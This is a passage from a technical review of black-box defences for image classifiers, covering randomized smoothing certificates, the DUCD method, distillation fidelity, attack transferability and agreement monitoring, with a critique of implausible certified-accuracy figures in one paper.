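$R$ is the certified radius, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 because a normal variable is less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean 90 per cent of the time. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is $0.25\times(1.28+1.28)$, or about 0.64. On a CIFAR-10 image, an attacker could reach that radius by changing one pixel value by 0.64 or all 3,072 values by 0.012 each, which is about three brightness levels.

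The proof is easiest to see with two classes. The noisy versions of an image form a cloud around it, and we know only that 90 per cent of the cloud falls in class A. In the worst case for the defender, the boundary of class A is a flat surface at right angles to the attacker's perturbation, with 90 per cent of the cloud on the near side. The surface then lies $1.28\sigma$ from the centre of the cloud. The attack moves the whole cloud towards the surface, and the majority changes only when the centre crosses it, which for $\sigma=0.5$ takes a distance of $1.28\times0.5=0.64$. With any other boundary, the attacker must move the image at least as far. The formula is also tight, because the classifier might have that flat boundary, and so nobody can prove a larger $\ell_2$ radius from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone.

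### Sampling, abstaining and training

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it. In Cohen and colleagues' procedure, the defender

1. classifies 100 noisy versions of the image and takes the most frequent class as the candidate;
2. classifies 100,000 more and counts how often the candidate appears;
3. computes a lower bound for $p_A$ that has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being too high, and uses one minus this bound for $p_B$;
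4. returns the class and its radius if the bound is above one half, and otherwise abstains.

The defender needs far fewer samples to answer users without certifying every image. On ImageNet with $\sigma=0.25$, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds for an answer based on 100 samples. The classifier abstained on 12 per cent of images with 100 samples and on 1 per cent with 10,000. Within the certified radius, an attacker can't make another class the most likely one, but can bring the two leading classes so close in probability that the system abstains most of the time. Designers of safety-critical applications have to plan for these abstentions.

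Even with the theorem, the smoothed classifier is only as good as $f$ is at recognising noisy images. A network trained only on ordinary photographs may do this badly, so Cohen and colleagues add the same kind of noise during training. An outside defender can't retrain the original this way but can retrain the copy, for instance by pairing noisy versions of each image with the original's stored answer for the clean image.

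Noise also lowers clean accuracy. In the ImageNet tests, the smoothed classifier got 67 per cent of unattacked images right at $\sigma=0.25$, 57 per cent at 0.5 and 44 per cent at 1.0. Li and colleagues give the clean accuracy of their unsmoothed copies but not of their smoothed ones, for which results start at a radius of 0.25. An owner would want that figure before replacing the original with a smoothed copy.

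### Thousands of evaluations for every image

In principle, a defender could smooth the original through its query interface, since the theorem holds for any $f$, but this would be slow and expensive. Li and colleagues use 4,000 noisy samples per image in their main tests. At the price and speed assumed earlier, certifying one image with that many samples would cost $4 and take nearly seven minutes.

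With a copy, the defender queries the original only to build the copy, then runs every noisy evaluation locally. DUCD's 20 million queries for CIFAR-10 would be enough to certify only 5,000 images on the original, at 4,000 queries each. If the defender stored 50,000 answers and reused them, building the copy would take fewer queries than certifying 13 images on the original. Local evaluation is also fast. Cohen and colleagues certified a CIFAR-10 image with 100,000 samples in 15 seconds on one graphics card, so 4,000 samples should take less than a second.

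### What the certificate covers

The certificate guarantees that the smoothed copy will give the same answer for every image within the radius, but not that the answer is right. Suppose the copy mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign in 90 per cent of the noisy versions. With $\sigma=0.5$, the certified radius for "yield" is 0.64, the same as for a correct answer with the same probabilities. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the system classifies correctly and certifies beyond a given radius. They can compute it because their test images are labelled, unlike the images a deployed system receives.

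The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the copy agrees with the original. If the original correctly recognises the stop sign but the copy doesn't, smoothing the copy does nothing to restore the correct answer. DUCD protects users by moving them from the vulnerable original to the copy, and it doesn't make the original any more robust. Anyone who can still reach the original by another route, such as an old version of the service, can attack it as before.

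The defender computes the radius around the image that arrives, which an attacker may already have changed. The radius is still useful if the perturbation is smaller than it, because the clean image then lies inside the certified region and would get the same answer. But the defender doesn't know how large the perturbation was. An attacker who ignores the size limit can move an image far into a wrong class's region, where most noisy versions get the same wrong answer and the certified radius is large.

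### Searching for radii in other norms

The formula above gives an $\ell_2$ radius. For other norms and noise distributions, Li and colleagues use a search from *UniCR* (Hong, Wang and Hong, 2022), which rests on the same worst-case argument as the $\ell_2$ proof. For a trial perturbation $\delta$ and noise with density $\mu$, the ratio $\mu(\varepsilon-\delta)/\mu(\varepsilon)$ compares how likely a noisy image is with and without the attack. In the worst case, $f$ outputs A where this ratio is lowest and B where it is highest, so the attack reduces the probability of A as much as possible. If A is still more likely than B after the attack in this worst case, $\delta$ is harmless. The perturbations that make A and B equally likely form a surface, which Hong and colleagues call the robustness boundary.

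The certified radius in any norm is the length, in that norm, of the shortest perturbation on this surface. The search has two stages:

1. For a given direction, it lengthens or shortens the perturbation by binary search until A and B are equal.
2. It then changes the direction to find a shorter perturbation, using particle swarm optimisation, in which many trial directions drift towards the best one found so far. After each move it repeats the binary search.

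The weakness is in the second stage. If the search misses the shortest perturbation, it returns a longer one, and the defender certifies a radius that is too large, which makes the guarantee false. Hong and colleagues admit that the minimum is hard to find in so many dimensions. They call their radii approximate and use symmetry to choose good starting directions. In their comparisons, the results are close to the known exact curves.

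With Gaussian noise, the defender doesn't need the search. The boundary is a sphere, so the $\ell_1$ radius equals the $\ell_2$ radius (the attacker changes a single pixel value), and the usual division of the $\ell_2$ radius by the square root of the number of pixel values gives the exact $\ell_\infty$ radius. The overall scores for Gaussian noise should follow the same rules, which provides a check on the search.

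On MNIST, Hong and colleagues report similar scores of 2.20 in $\ell_2$ and 2.26 in $\ell_1$. Their $\ell_\infty$ score is 0.088, about 12 per cent above the 0.079 that the division gives. In Li and colleagues' tests on SVHN, the $\ell_2$ score is 1.424 and the $\ell_1$ score is 1.622, which is 14 per cent too high. The $\ell_\infty$ score is 0.071, nearly three times the expected 0.026. Sampling error might account for some of these deviations, but they are all upward, which is the dangerous direction.

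### Choosing the shape of the noise

The defender can also change the noise distribution. Li and colleagues try densities proportional to $e^{-|x/\alpha|^\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets the shape and $\alpha$ the width. Laplace noise, with a sharp peak and heavy tails, has $\beta=1$, and Gaussian noise has $\beta=2$. Larger values give a flatter middle and thinner tails. For each shape, they train a ResNet-18 on SVHN with the noise, certify test images with 1,000 samples each, and plot certified accuracy against radius. They score each shape by the area under this curve, using the best accuracy among four noise levels at each radius.

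| Shape $\beta$ | Score in $\ell_1$ | Score in $\ell_2$ | Score in $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.994 | 0.722 | 0.023 |
| 1 (Laplace) | 1.741 | 0.894 | 0.041 |
| 2 (Gaussian) | 1.622 | 1.424 | 0.071 |
| 2.75 | 1.569 | 1.708 | 0.079 |
| 4 | 1.459 | 1.264 | 0.056 |

The best shapes are 0.75 for $\ell_1$ and 2.75 for $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$. The gain over Gaussian noise is 20 per cent in $\ell_2$ and 11 per cent in $\ell_\infty$, and the gain over Laplace noise is 15 per cent in $\ell_1$. Tuning the shape requires retraining the network for each value, which is another thing a defender can do with a copy but not with the original.

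The size of these gains is doubtful. When Hong and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on MNIST, the best shape beat Gaussian noise by only 0.4 per cent in $\ell_2$ and Laplace noise by 3 per cent in $\ell_1$. The datasets and networks differ, but the search may also overstate the radii more for some shapes than for others. A deployed copy would probably gain less than the scores suggest, since it runs at a single noise level rather than the best one for each radius.

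The choice of noise also doesn't affect DUCD's main results, because for those Li and colleagues went back to plain Laplace noise for $\ell_1$ and plain Gaussian noise for $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$.

### Certification as a filter

Li and colleagues also describe a variant that still uses the original classifier to answer users. The system tries to certify each incoming image with the smoothed copy, sends those that pass to the original, and discards the rest. They call this purification, but it is closer to detection because it doesn't alter any image.

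In their CIFAR-10 test, with 1,000 samples per image, close to 100 per cent of images passed the filter at a noise level of zero, and more than 90 per cent passed at higher levels. They conclude that the filter doesn't remove clean images and that it makes the original more robust. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second needs two figures they don't give: the share of attacked images the filter stops and the original's accuracy on those it lets through.

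It isn't clear whether the noise level is the size of a disturbance in the incoming image or the amount of smoothing noise. If it is the disturbance, the filter lets through more than nine in ten disturbed images. If it is the smoothing noise, the result at zero noise is trivial, because 1,000 identical images always get the same answer, and the certified radius is zero.

The certificate doesn't transfer to the original either. It covers the copy's answer, but the user receives the original's. An image in a very stable region of the copy may lie close to a decision boundary of the original.

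### The reported results

The main table in Li and colleagues' paper compares DUCD with three other systems on CIFAR-10. ZO-AE-DS, from Zhang and colleagues, is a black-box defence that uses estimated gradients to train a denoiser rather than a copy. The other two smooth the original classifier, which requires the owner's cooperation. One follows Cohen and colleagues, and the other, WUCD, uses DUCD's certification. The figures below are certified accuracies in per cent at five of the twelve $\ell_2$ radii. The score is the area under the certified accuracy curve between radii 0.25 and 3.00.

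| System | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-AE-DS | 12.92 | 12.65 | 11.68 | 11.09 | 10.55 | 0.315 |
| Original, standard smoothing | 75.41 | 65.20 | 45.40 | 33.52 | 26.17 | 1.144 |
| Original, WUCD | 77.52 | 64.94 | 49.39 | 34.10 | 26.07 | 1.159 |
| DUCD, copy from all training images | 76.00 | 64.28 | 49.15 | 33.20 | 26.71 | 1.162 |
| DUCD, copy from the other half of the training set | 74.63 | 63.29 | 49.18 | 33.86 | 27.25 | 1.157 |
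| DUCD, copy from CIFAR-10.1 | 76.54 | 65.24 | 46.92 | 29.54 | 24.77 | 1.082 |

By these figures, smoothing a copy works as well as smoothing the original, and a copy made from somewhat different photographs loses only a few points at the larger radii. The differences between the top rows mean little, because standard smoothing and WUCD differ by four points at a radius of 1.00 even though they use the same Gaussian noise on the same original and should agree almost exactly.

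It is believable that the copy is about as robust as the original. Two networks that learned to handle noise on the same sort of photographs would probably be similarly robust even without distillation. The absolute robustness figures are much harder to believe.

Some of the problems are small. In the $\ell_1$ part of the table, WUCD's certified accuracy rises from 36.14 per cent at radius 1.75 to 39.90 per cent at 2.00 (perhaps a misprint for 33.90). Certified accuracy can't rise with the radius, because every image certified at 2.00 is also certified at 1.75. Li and colleagues say they tested 500 images, which would make every accuracy a multiple of 0.2 per cent, but most entries are not. In the text, they put DUCD's lead over standard smoothing at 6.33, 3.50 and 1.81 per cent in the three norms, but the scores in the table give 5.3, 1.6 and 0.2. In the same passage they call the system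 NBCD, so the passage may describe an earlier version of the table.

### A rival at the level of guessing

The most striking comparison is with ZO-AE-DS, which scores 12.92 per cent against DUCD's 76.00. Guessing among ten classes gives 10 per cent. ZO-AE-DS's accuracy also hardly falls as the radius grows, as would happen if it gave nearly every image the same class. Such a system would be right on about a tenth of the test set, and those correct answers would be certified at any radius because no perturbation would change them.

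Zhang and colleagues report 54.87 per cent for ZO-AE-DS on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 64/255, or 0.251, which would cut DUCD's lead from 63 points to 21. The networks differ, so this isn't an exact comparison either, but something clearly went wrong with the baseline. One possible cause is that Li and colleagues allowed it only 20 million queries, enough for about two passes through the training images, and a denoiser may well need more. In that case, DUCD would still be the better choice with that many queries, but the table wouldn't show how good ZO-AE-DS can be.

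### Radii that are too large

The standard smoothing row can be checked against earlier work, because it is supposed to be Cohen and colleagues' method on the same dataset. Hong and colleagues also ran that method with 4,000 samples and 500 test images, the same numbers that Li and colleagues report.

| $\ell_2$ radius | As reported by Li and colleagues (%) | Cohen and colleagues' own results (%) | Rerun by Hong and colleagues (%) |
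|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75.41 | 61 | – |
| 0.50 | 65.20 | 43 | 38.6 |
| 1.00 | 45.40 | 22 | 17.4 |
| 1.50 | 38.22 | 13 | 8.6 |
| 2.00 | 33.52 | 7 | 3.4 |

At a radius of 2.00, the new figure is nearly five times the original result and ten times the rerun. A better network might add some points at small radii, but it seems unlikely to produce an increase this large.

Different units could explain much of the gap. Many CIFAR-10 programs divide the pixel values by their standard deviation, roughly 0.25, which makes every distance about four times larger. If Li and colleagues measured radii on such values, their radius of 1.00 would be 0.25 in ordinary units, and their 45.40 per cent for ordinary smoothing would compare with 61 per cent. Their radius of 2.00 would be 0.5, and their 33.52 per cent would compare with 43 per cent. Those results are believable. But DUCD would then lose its lead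 over ZO-AE-DS, because its accuracy at 0.25 in ordinary units would be 49.15 per cent, lower than the 54.87 per cent that Zhang and colleagues report for ZO-AE-DS.

A change of units can't explain the last column. The number of samples limits the radius that anyone can certify, even if every noisy version gets the same class. With $n$ samples and an allowed error probability $a$, the limit is

$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(a^{1/n}\big).$$

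For $n=4{,}000$ and the usual $a=0.001$, $a^{1/n}$ is 0.99827 and the largest radius that can be certified is $2.92\sigma$. The highest noise level in the tests is 1.0, so the certified accuracy at radius 3.00 should be zero, but the table gives 26.71 per cent for DUCD. Li and colleagues don't state their error probability. If it were 0.01, the limit would be 3.05, which is just enough. But for more than a quarter of the test images, the classifier would then have to give all 4,000 noisy versions of the image the same class, under very heavy noise.

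Their pseudocode suggests another explanation. It compares the leading class's raw share of the samples with a threshold, without allowing for sampling error. If they also computed radii from raw shares, 4,000 samples that all agreed would give $p_A=1$ and an infinite radius. The limit would then not appear in the results, but the radii wouldn't be certified.

### An impossible column

The $\ell_\infty$ results fail a simpler test. Li and colleagues report that DUCD is certifiably right on 55.26 per cent of images at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.75 and on 49.20 per cent at 1.00. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker who can change each value by up to 0.5, which both radii allow, can turn every photograph into the same flat grey. If a classifier's answer survives that change, it must give the photograph and the grey image the same class. The classifier can therefore be certifiably right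 on images from only one of the ten classes, or at most 10 per cent of the test set.

The sampling limit is even stricter. An $\ell_2$ radius of 2.92 corresponds to an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $2.92/55.4$, or 0.053, about 13 brightness levels. The smallest radius in the $\ell_\infty$ part of the table, 0.25, is nearly five times that. By comparison, Hong and colleagues report $\ell_\infty$ radii from 2/255 to 10/255. Standard smoothing certified 43.6 per cent of images at the smallest of these radii and 2.6 per cent at the largest.

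Different units don't explain these figures. If the pixel values were four times larger, the grey-image argument would apply from a radius of about 2, but DUCD still has 31.09 per cent at 2.25. If the column counted brightness levels out of 255, a radius of 3.00 would equal an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.65. The $\ell_2$ results imply about 59 per cent at that radius, not the reported 26.42.

The most likely cause is that Li and colleagues used the $\ell_2$ formula for every norm. They give $R=\frac{\sigma}{2}(t_A-t_B)$ as the radius "in the $\ell_p$ norm", without any conversion, although their search procedure would give different values. Using that formula throughout would produce nearly the same accuracies in all three norms, as the table shows. At a radius of 1.00, DUCD's accuracy is 49.50 per cent in $\ell_1$, 49.15 in $\ell_2$ and 49.20 in $\ell_\infty$. The SVHN scores in the same paper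 are at most 0.079 in $\ell_\infty$, compared with 1.156 here, so they must have come from a different calculation.

Li and colleagues published the work in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in September 2025. In the journal abstract, they again claim that DUCD matches the accuracy of white-box defences, and they mention no correction. Anyone who wants to rely on a certified radius from DUCD should recompute it with the Gaussian formula, using pixel values between 0 and 1, and divide the result by 55.4 to get an $\ell_\infty$ radius.

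## What happens when the copy and the original disagree

A defender who trains a purifier on the copy can measure how well it protects the copy, but users depend on how well it protects the original. How much these two results can differ depends on how often the networks disagree.

### A limit on the original's error

Let $z$ be an attacked image after purification and $y$ its true class. Write $T(z)$ for the class the original returns and $A(z)$ for the copy's. If the original gets $z$ wrong, then either the copy gets it wrong too, or the copy gets it right and the two disagree. Every mistake by the original is therefore also a mistake by the copy, a disagreement, or both, which gives

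$$\mathbb P[T(z)\neq y]\;\le\;\mathbb P[A(z)\neq y]+\mathbb P[T(z)\neq A(z)].$$

The left side is the share of attacked images that users see misclassified. The first term on the right is the copy's error on the same purified images, which the defender reduces by training the purifier. The second term is the disagreement on those images, and the defender reduces it mainly by making a better copy.

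Take an invented example with 1,000 attacked images. After purification, the copy misclassifies 120 of them, and the two networks disagree on 80. The original then misclassifies at most 200, or 20 per cent. It reaches 200 if the copy is right on all 80 disputed images and the original repeats all of the copy's mistakes. If the original is right on all 80 instead, it misclassifies only 40. The exact relation, with $e_T$ and $e_A$ for the two error rates on these images, is

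$$e_T=e_A+\mathbb P[\text{only the original is wrong}]-\mathbb P[\text{only the copy is wrong}].$$

The defender has to measure all of this on purified attacked images. Suppose the same two networks disagree on only 3 per cent of clean images. A defender who put that figure into the bound would promise an error of at most 15 per cent, when the true error could be 20 per cent. Disagreement is likely to be higher on purified attacked images, because attacks push images towards class boundaries and purifiers leave traces that were absent from both networks' training data. Theagarajan and Bhanu report accuracy on clean images, as do Li and colleagues, but neither paper gives the disagreement on purified attacked images.

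The result also depends on how the attack was computed. An attack computed on the copy may leave the original's answer unchanged. An attacker who queries the original directly looks for images that the original misclassifies, regardless of how the copy classifies them. The two models can then disagree very often, and the bound, though still valid, provides almost no guarantee.

A defender with labelled images doesn't strictly need the bound, because they can attack the images, purify them, send them to the original and count its mistakes. This takes one query per image, the same as measuring disagreement. The bound is more useful for finding the cause of a poor result. If the copy's own error is high, the purifier needs improving, and if the disagreement is high, the copy does. The bound also helps once the system is in service, when the defender can count disagreements but not mistakes.

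### Whether the copy's accuracy is a ceiling

A classifier defended with a mediocre copy can be more accurate under attack than the copy is without one. On MIO-TCD, the set of traffic-camera photographs, Theagarajan and Bhanu's defended original reached 85.80 per cent accuracy under IFGSM at a perturbation of 0.05, while the copy reached only 84.51 per cent on clean images.

This is possible because the purifier only has to produce an image that the original can recognise. The original was about ten points more accurate than the copy on clean images, so it must have been right where the copy was wrong on at least about a tenth of them. Those images count in the original's favour in the exact relation above.

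The example is narrow, though. Under BIM and PGD, the defended original's accuracy was slightly below the copy's clean accuracy, and with twice the perturbation it was seven to ten points below. The defended original didn't beat the copy's clean accuracy on any of the other three datasets in the main tests. All the attacks were transfer attacks, and the defended figures may leave out rejected images. So the result shows that a defended original can exceed the copy's clean accuracy, but not that it usually does.

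If the copy answers users, as in DUCD, the defended system can't be more accurate than the copy. When Li and colleagues copied a ResNet-50 using CIFAR-10.1, the error rate on clean images rose from 6.44 to 12.10 per cent. Replacing the original with this copy would nearly double the number of mistakes, even before smoothing added more. The certificate wouldn't help, because it guarantees only that the copy's answers are stable.

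Once the copy replaces the original, disagreement between them changes the answers users see, but it doesn't add to the users' error, because the original is no longer in use. If the two networks are equally accurate and disagree on 5 per cent of images, one answer in 20 changes on the day of the replacement. That could be a nuisance for a customer who has built other software around the old answers.

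### Same answers, different reasons

Two networks can agree on every ordinary image and still respond quite differently to an attack. Suppose every stop sign in a set of pictures is octagonal and red, and every other sign is round and blue. If the original classifies signs by shape and the copy by colour, they will agree on every picture, but the original's gradient will reflect only shape and the copy's only colour.

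Suppose the copy recognises signs by colour and the original recognises them by shape. An attack that turns a stop sign blue then fools the copy but not the original. A purifier trained on such attacks could learn to recolour each sign to match its shape, and it would pass every test the defender ran on the copy. But if an attacker makes a stop sign round, which fools the original, the purifier will paint the sign blue and the copy will be fooled too.

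Real networks also differ, though less neatly. In an example from *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025), a ResNet-18 and a Swin, a newer type of image network, classify a photograph of a snake identically, but the ResNet relies on the snake's belly and the Swin on its head and tail. The paper gives such differences as one reason attacks that work on one network often fail on another. *RobustBlack* (2024) lists other explanations from the literature, including how similar the two networks' boundaries and gradient directions are, and how smoothly the loss changes around an image.

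Theagarajan and Bhanu found that some combinations of purifiers in their own system produced images with lower uncertainty but also lower accuracy. They suggest that the detector and the original learned slightly different features, so an image that is adversarial to the detector need not be adversarial to the original. They expect this to affect only images near a class boundary, which they call a very small part of the dataset.

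That may be true of clean images, but attacks, especially weak ones, tend to leave images near a decision boundary. The reverse case, in which an image fools the original but the detector doesn't flag it, is more dangerous than the one the paper describes because the system lets the image through.

### How closely students match their teachers

Recent work suggests that distillation does not remove these differences, even with ample capacity and data. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) gave their students the teacher's architecture, starting weights, training images and full probabilities. They compared these students with networks trained only on the true labels, which had the same starting weights but saw the images in a different order.

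| Teacher | Accuracy of students (%) | Students' disagreement with the teacher (%) | Disagreement without distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on SVHN | 95.4 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet | 60.5 | 15.1 | 15.3 |
| ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet, with altered training images | 64.2 | 13.6 | 19.6 |

The figures are for students trained with a loss that gave the teacher's probabilities 90 per cent of the weight. In the first two rows, distillation barely improved agreement. The SVHN teacher and its students each misclassified just under 5 per cent of the test images, so they could have disagreed on up to about 9.4 per cent of the images. They actually disagreed on a little under half that many.

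This is probably because these teachers had memorised their training images. The Tiny ImageNet teacher got 99.98 per cent of them right, so its answers contained almost no information beyond the true labels. In the last row, the teacher trained on randomly altered images and got only 84 per cent of its training images right. Its answers then gave the students more information, and disagreement fell by six points.

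An outside defender should therefore prefer images that the original hasn't memorised. Defenders who receive only hard labels probably face a harder task than the students in the table.

Mason-Williams and colleagues found that when distillation did improve agreement, it did so mostly on the teacher's mistakes. With the altered training images, agreement on those mistakes rose by about 12 points, far more than on correct answers. They regard this as a safety problem, which it is if the copy answers users. But it is useful when the copy only stands in for the original while the purifier is trained, because the purifier should be trained on the same weaknesses it will have to handle in the original.

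Other studies suggest that distillation does not produce an exact copy. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), the student's agreement with the teacher was always below 100 per cent, even when both had the same architecture. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher, although it studies language models.

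### How well attacks carry over

A purifier trained on attacks against the copy needs those attacks to resemble the ones that harm the original. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) provide the most detailed recent evidence on what makes attacks carry over from one network to another in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* They trained 60 networks to tell real faces from manipulated ones, using six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images. They attacked each network and tested the resulting images on the other 59.

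With AutoAttack, 99.78 per cent of attacks succeeded against the network they were computed on, but only 7.21 per cent on average against the others. A second attack, also designed to withstand small rotations, shifts and noise, succeeded 99.96 per cent of the time against the network it was computed on and 19.52 per cent on average against the others. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate rose when the network under attack shared a property with the one used to compute the attack, with their other measured properties held fixed.

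| Shared property | AutoAttack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Same pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Same training images | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Same broad family of architecture | 3.73 | 7.12 |

A defender who knows or can guess the original's architecture and pretraining should therefore copy both, especially since many classifiers start from the same public weights. The average success rates are probably too pessimistic for a copy, because Mamede and colleagues trained each detector separately, often on different kinds of forgery, while a copy learns from the original's answers.

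Another test used the most effective attack for each image from all the networks that had neither the target's architecture nor its complete training set. The success rate rose to 64.48 per cent. This is an upper limit, because an attacker could reach it only by knowing which attack would work, but it means that different networks expose different weaknesses. Training a purifier on attacks from one copy may therefore leave out many of the perturbations that fool the original. The defender could train several copies with different architectures on the same stored answers, then train the purifier on attacks against all of them. The extra copies take computing time but no extra queries.

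The defender could also change how the copy is trained. According to *Defense That Attacks* (2025), attacks built against an ordinarily trained network tend to exploit features peculiar to that network, so they work less well on other targets unless those have learned very similar features. Attacks built against an adversarially trained network exploit more general features and work on a wider range of targets. An adversarially trained copy might therefore be better for training the purifier, but it would imitate an ordinarily trained original less closely, so it would make sense to use it alongside an ordinary copy.

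Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri (2025) report much more encouraging results in *Teach Me to Trick*. They distilled a ResNet-18 from two CIFAR-10 teachers, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-161. PGD attacks on this student fooled a GoogLeNet 95 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for attacks on the two teachers together. But the attacks typically changed a pixel value by about 25 brightness levels out of 255, while Mamede and colleagues allowed at most 8. Changes that large are bound to carry over more easily. The GoogLeNet also wasn't one of the teachers, so the test doesn't measure how well attacks carry from a copy to its own original.

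Pradhan and colleagues also found that raising the distillation temperature from 1 to 5 made the attacks carry over less well. Mason-Williams and colleagues likewise report that the student resembles the teacher less at higher temperatures. High temperatures may help train a small, accurate network, as they did for Hinton and colleagues, but a defender who receives scores should probably try a temperature of 1 first.

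### When the original changes

Theagarajan and Bhanu assume that the original stays fixed, which is often untrue of commercial services. *Did the Model Change?* (2021), a study of online prediction services, found that providers update their models frequently and that some updates make performance substantially worse.

When the original answers from behind a purifier, an update to it reaches users at once, but the purifier and the detector's thresholds still fit the old version. When the copy answers, users don't see any improvement or deterioration from the update, and any valid certificates they had still hold.

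Some originals give different answers to the same image even when they haven't been updated. Suppose a randomised original returns its usual answer 97 per cent of the time and one other answer the rest of the time. A copy that always gives the same answer can agree with it at most 97 per cent of the time. Two queries with the same image will get different answers in 5.8 per cent of cases ($2\times0.97\times0.03$), so the defender should send some images twice to measure this variation before attributing disagreements to the copy. Using the most frequent of several answers as the training label reduces this noise but requires several times as many queries.

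A personalised original is harder to deal with because its answers depend on the account, the region or the user's history, so the defender may make a faithful copy of a version that few users see. To avoid this, the defender can query through accounts that resemble those of typical users, or the owner can provide a test account for each version. The owner could also tell the defender about each update, which would take less work than any statistical test. Monitoring is still worthwhile in case the owner forgets.

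### Monitoring agreement

To check whether the original has changed, the defender can keep a fixed set of images with the original's answers and send them again at intervals. This is the simplest check, and it doesn't require the copy. If the original is deterministic, one changed answer proves that something has changed. An update that alters a share $c$ of answers goes unnoticed on $n$ randomly chosen images with probability $(1-c)^n$. For a 95 per cent chance of noticing, the defender needs 59 images if the update alters 5 per cent of answers, 299 if it alters 1 per cent and 2,995 if it alters 0.1 per cent. Choosing images on which the copy is nearly undecided should reduce these numbers, because an update is more likely to change the original's answers on those images.

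This check won't detect the problem that arises if users start sending new kinds of images. The original stays the same, but the copy may imitate it badly on those images. With a purifier, the defender can watch for this without extra queries, because the original already classifies every image that the defence passes on. The defender only has to run the copy on the same image and compare the outputs. If the copy answers users, the defender has to send a sample of their images to the original, which takes extra queries and may need the users' permission.

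Ordinary traffic contains few attacks, so neither check measures the disagreement that appears in the bound. For that, the defender should regularly attack some fresh images, purify them and send them to the original. Let $d_0$ be the usual disagreement on such images and $d_1$ the higher level that the defender wants to detect. The approximate number of images needed is

$$n=\left(\frac{z_a\sqrt{d_0(1-d_0)}+z_b\sqrt{d_1(1-d_1)}}{d_1-d_0}\right)^2,$$

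where $z_a$ sets the rate of false alarms and $z_b$ the chance of detection. For a 90 per cent chance of detection, $z_b$ is 1.28. The table assumes that agreement is normally 95 per cent and that the defender knows this figure accurately from earlier tests.

| Agreement falls from 95% to | Images needed, 5% false alarms ($z_a=1.645$) | Images needed, 0.1% false alarms ($z_a=3.09$) |
|---|---|---|
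| 94% | 4,400 | 9,600 |
| 93% | 1,200 | 2,500 |
| 90% | 220 | 450 |
| 85% | 70 | 130 |

A defender who tests every day should use the last column, because a 5 per cent rate would cause a false alarm about every 20 days. Detecting a drop of two points then takes 2,500 queries a day, which costs $2.50 at the earlier assumed price of $1 per thousand images. If the defender estimates the normal level from only one earlier sample of the same size, the required number of queries roughly doubles.

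An overall agreement rate can hide a failure in one class. If an update ruined recognition of one of 43 equally common traffic signs, agreement would fall by at most 2.3 percentage points. *Did the Model Change?* therefore estimates changes in the whole confusion matrix, the table of how often images of each class receive each answer. Its method, MASA, needs fewer queries than ordinary sampling. A defender could at least test the most safety-critical classes separately.

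An alarm doesn't necessarily mean that the defence has got worse. The owner may have corrected mistakes that the copy still makes, in which case disagreement rises while the original's error falls. To find out, somebody has to label only the disputed images, because the others contribute equally to both error rates. In a test of 2,500 images with 7 per cent disagreement, that means labelling 175. If the original is now wrong on more of the disputed images than before, the defender should query it again, retrain the copy and then refit the defence.

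## How the defences fare against attackers who query them

Attackers who can query a deployed system can search for images that the whole system gets wrong, so they don't have to guess where the copy and the original disagree. Theagarajan and Bhanu tested their defence with six query-based attacks, and Li and colleagues tested DUCD with two. These results are weaker evidence than they look, because neither paper reports a test in which the attacker clearly queried the defended system.

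### Replay, transfer and live tests

Researchers can test a defence against a black-box attacker in three ways:

- In a *replay test*, they run a query-based attack on the undefended original, save the finished images and send them to the defended system.
- In a *transfer test*, they compute adversarial images on an attacker's copy and send those to the defended system. The attacker's copy may imitate the original alone or, as in DBMA's tests, the whole defended system.
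- In a *live test*, the attacker queries the complete defended system from start to finish and uses its answers to choose each change to the image.

Only a live test, in which the attacker queries the defended classifier, measures how well a defence withstands a query-based attack. Suppose a picture is a single value, and the original classifier assigns class A below 0.5 and class B above it. The clean picture has the value 0.45, the attacker may change it by up to 0.1, and a purifier lowers every value by 0.03. An attack on the undefended original stops at 0.51, where the label has just changed. A replay test sends that same picture through the defence. The purifier lowers it to 0.48, the original returns A, and the defence appears to work. In a live test, the attacker sees that 0.51 still returns A and continues to 0.54. The purifier lowers this to 0.51, the original returns B, and the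 attack succeeds.

Other work on purifiers tests query-based and transfer attacks separately. *ADBM* (2024) describes a purifier built on a diffusion model (a generative network that removes noise from images). It reports tests with three query-based attacks, Square, RayS and SPSA, using 5,000 search steps for the first two, and a separate transfer test with images computed on the undefended classifier. The attacks were very effective without the purifier but hardly lowered accuracy once it was added. *Purify++* (2023) also reports tests with Square and with SPSA, at 1,280 queries. The attackers in *ADBM* knew nothing about the purifier, however, so its results don't cover adaptive attacks.

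### Six attacks on the undefended original

Theagarajan and Bhanu used SimBA, NES, SPSA, ZOO, the Boundary attack and NAttack, which learns a distribution of images around the clean one so that most samples from it are adversarial. They allowed 1,000 queries per image and a perturbation of 0.1. In this replay test, they attacked the original classifier without any defence, then passed the finished images through the detector and purifiers.

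| Attack | GTSRB, without → with defence (%) | MS-Celeb, without → with defence (%) | CIFAR-10, without → with defence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 22.73 → 83.07 | 17.06 → 62.91 | 20.47 → 64.80 |
| NES | 27.02 → 80.18 | 16.54 → 60.29 | 24.58 → 66.19 |
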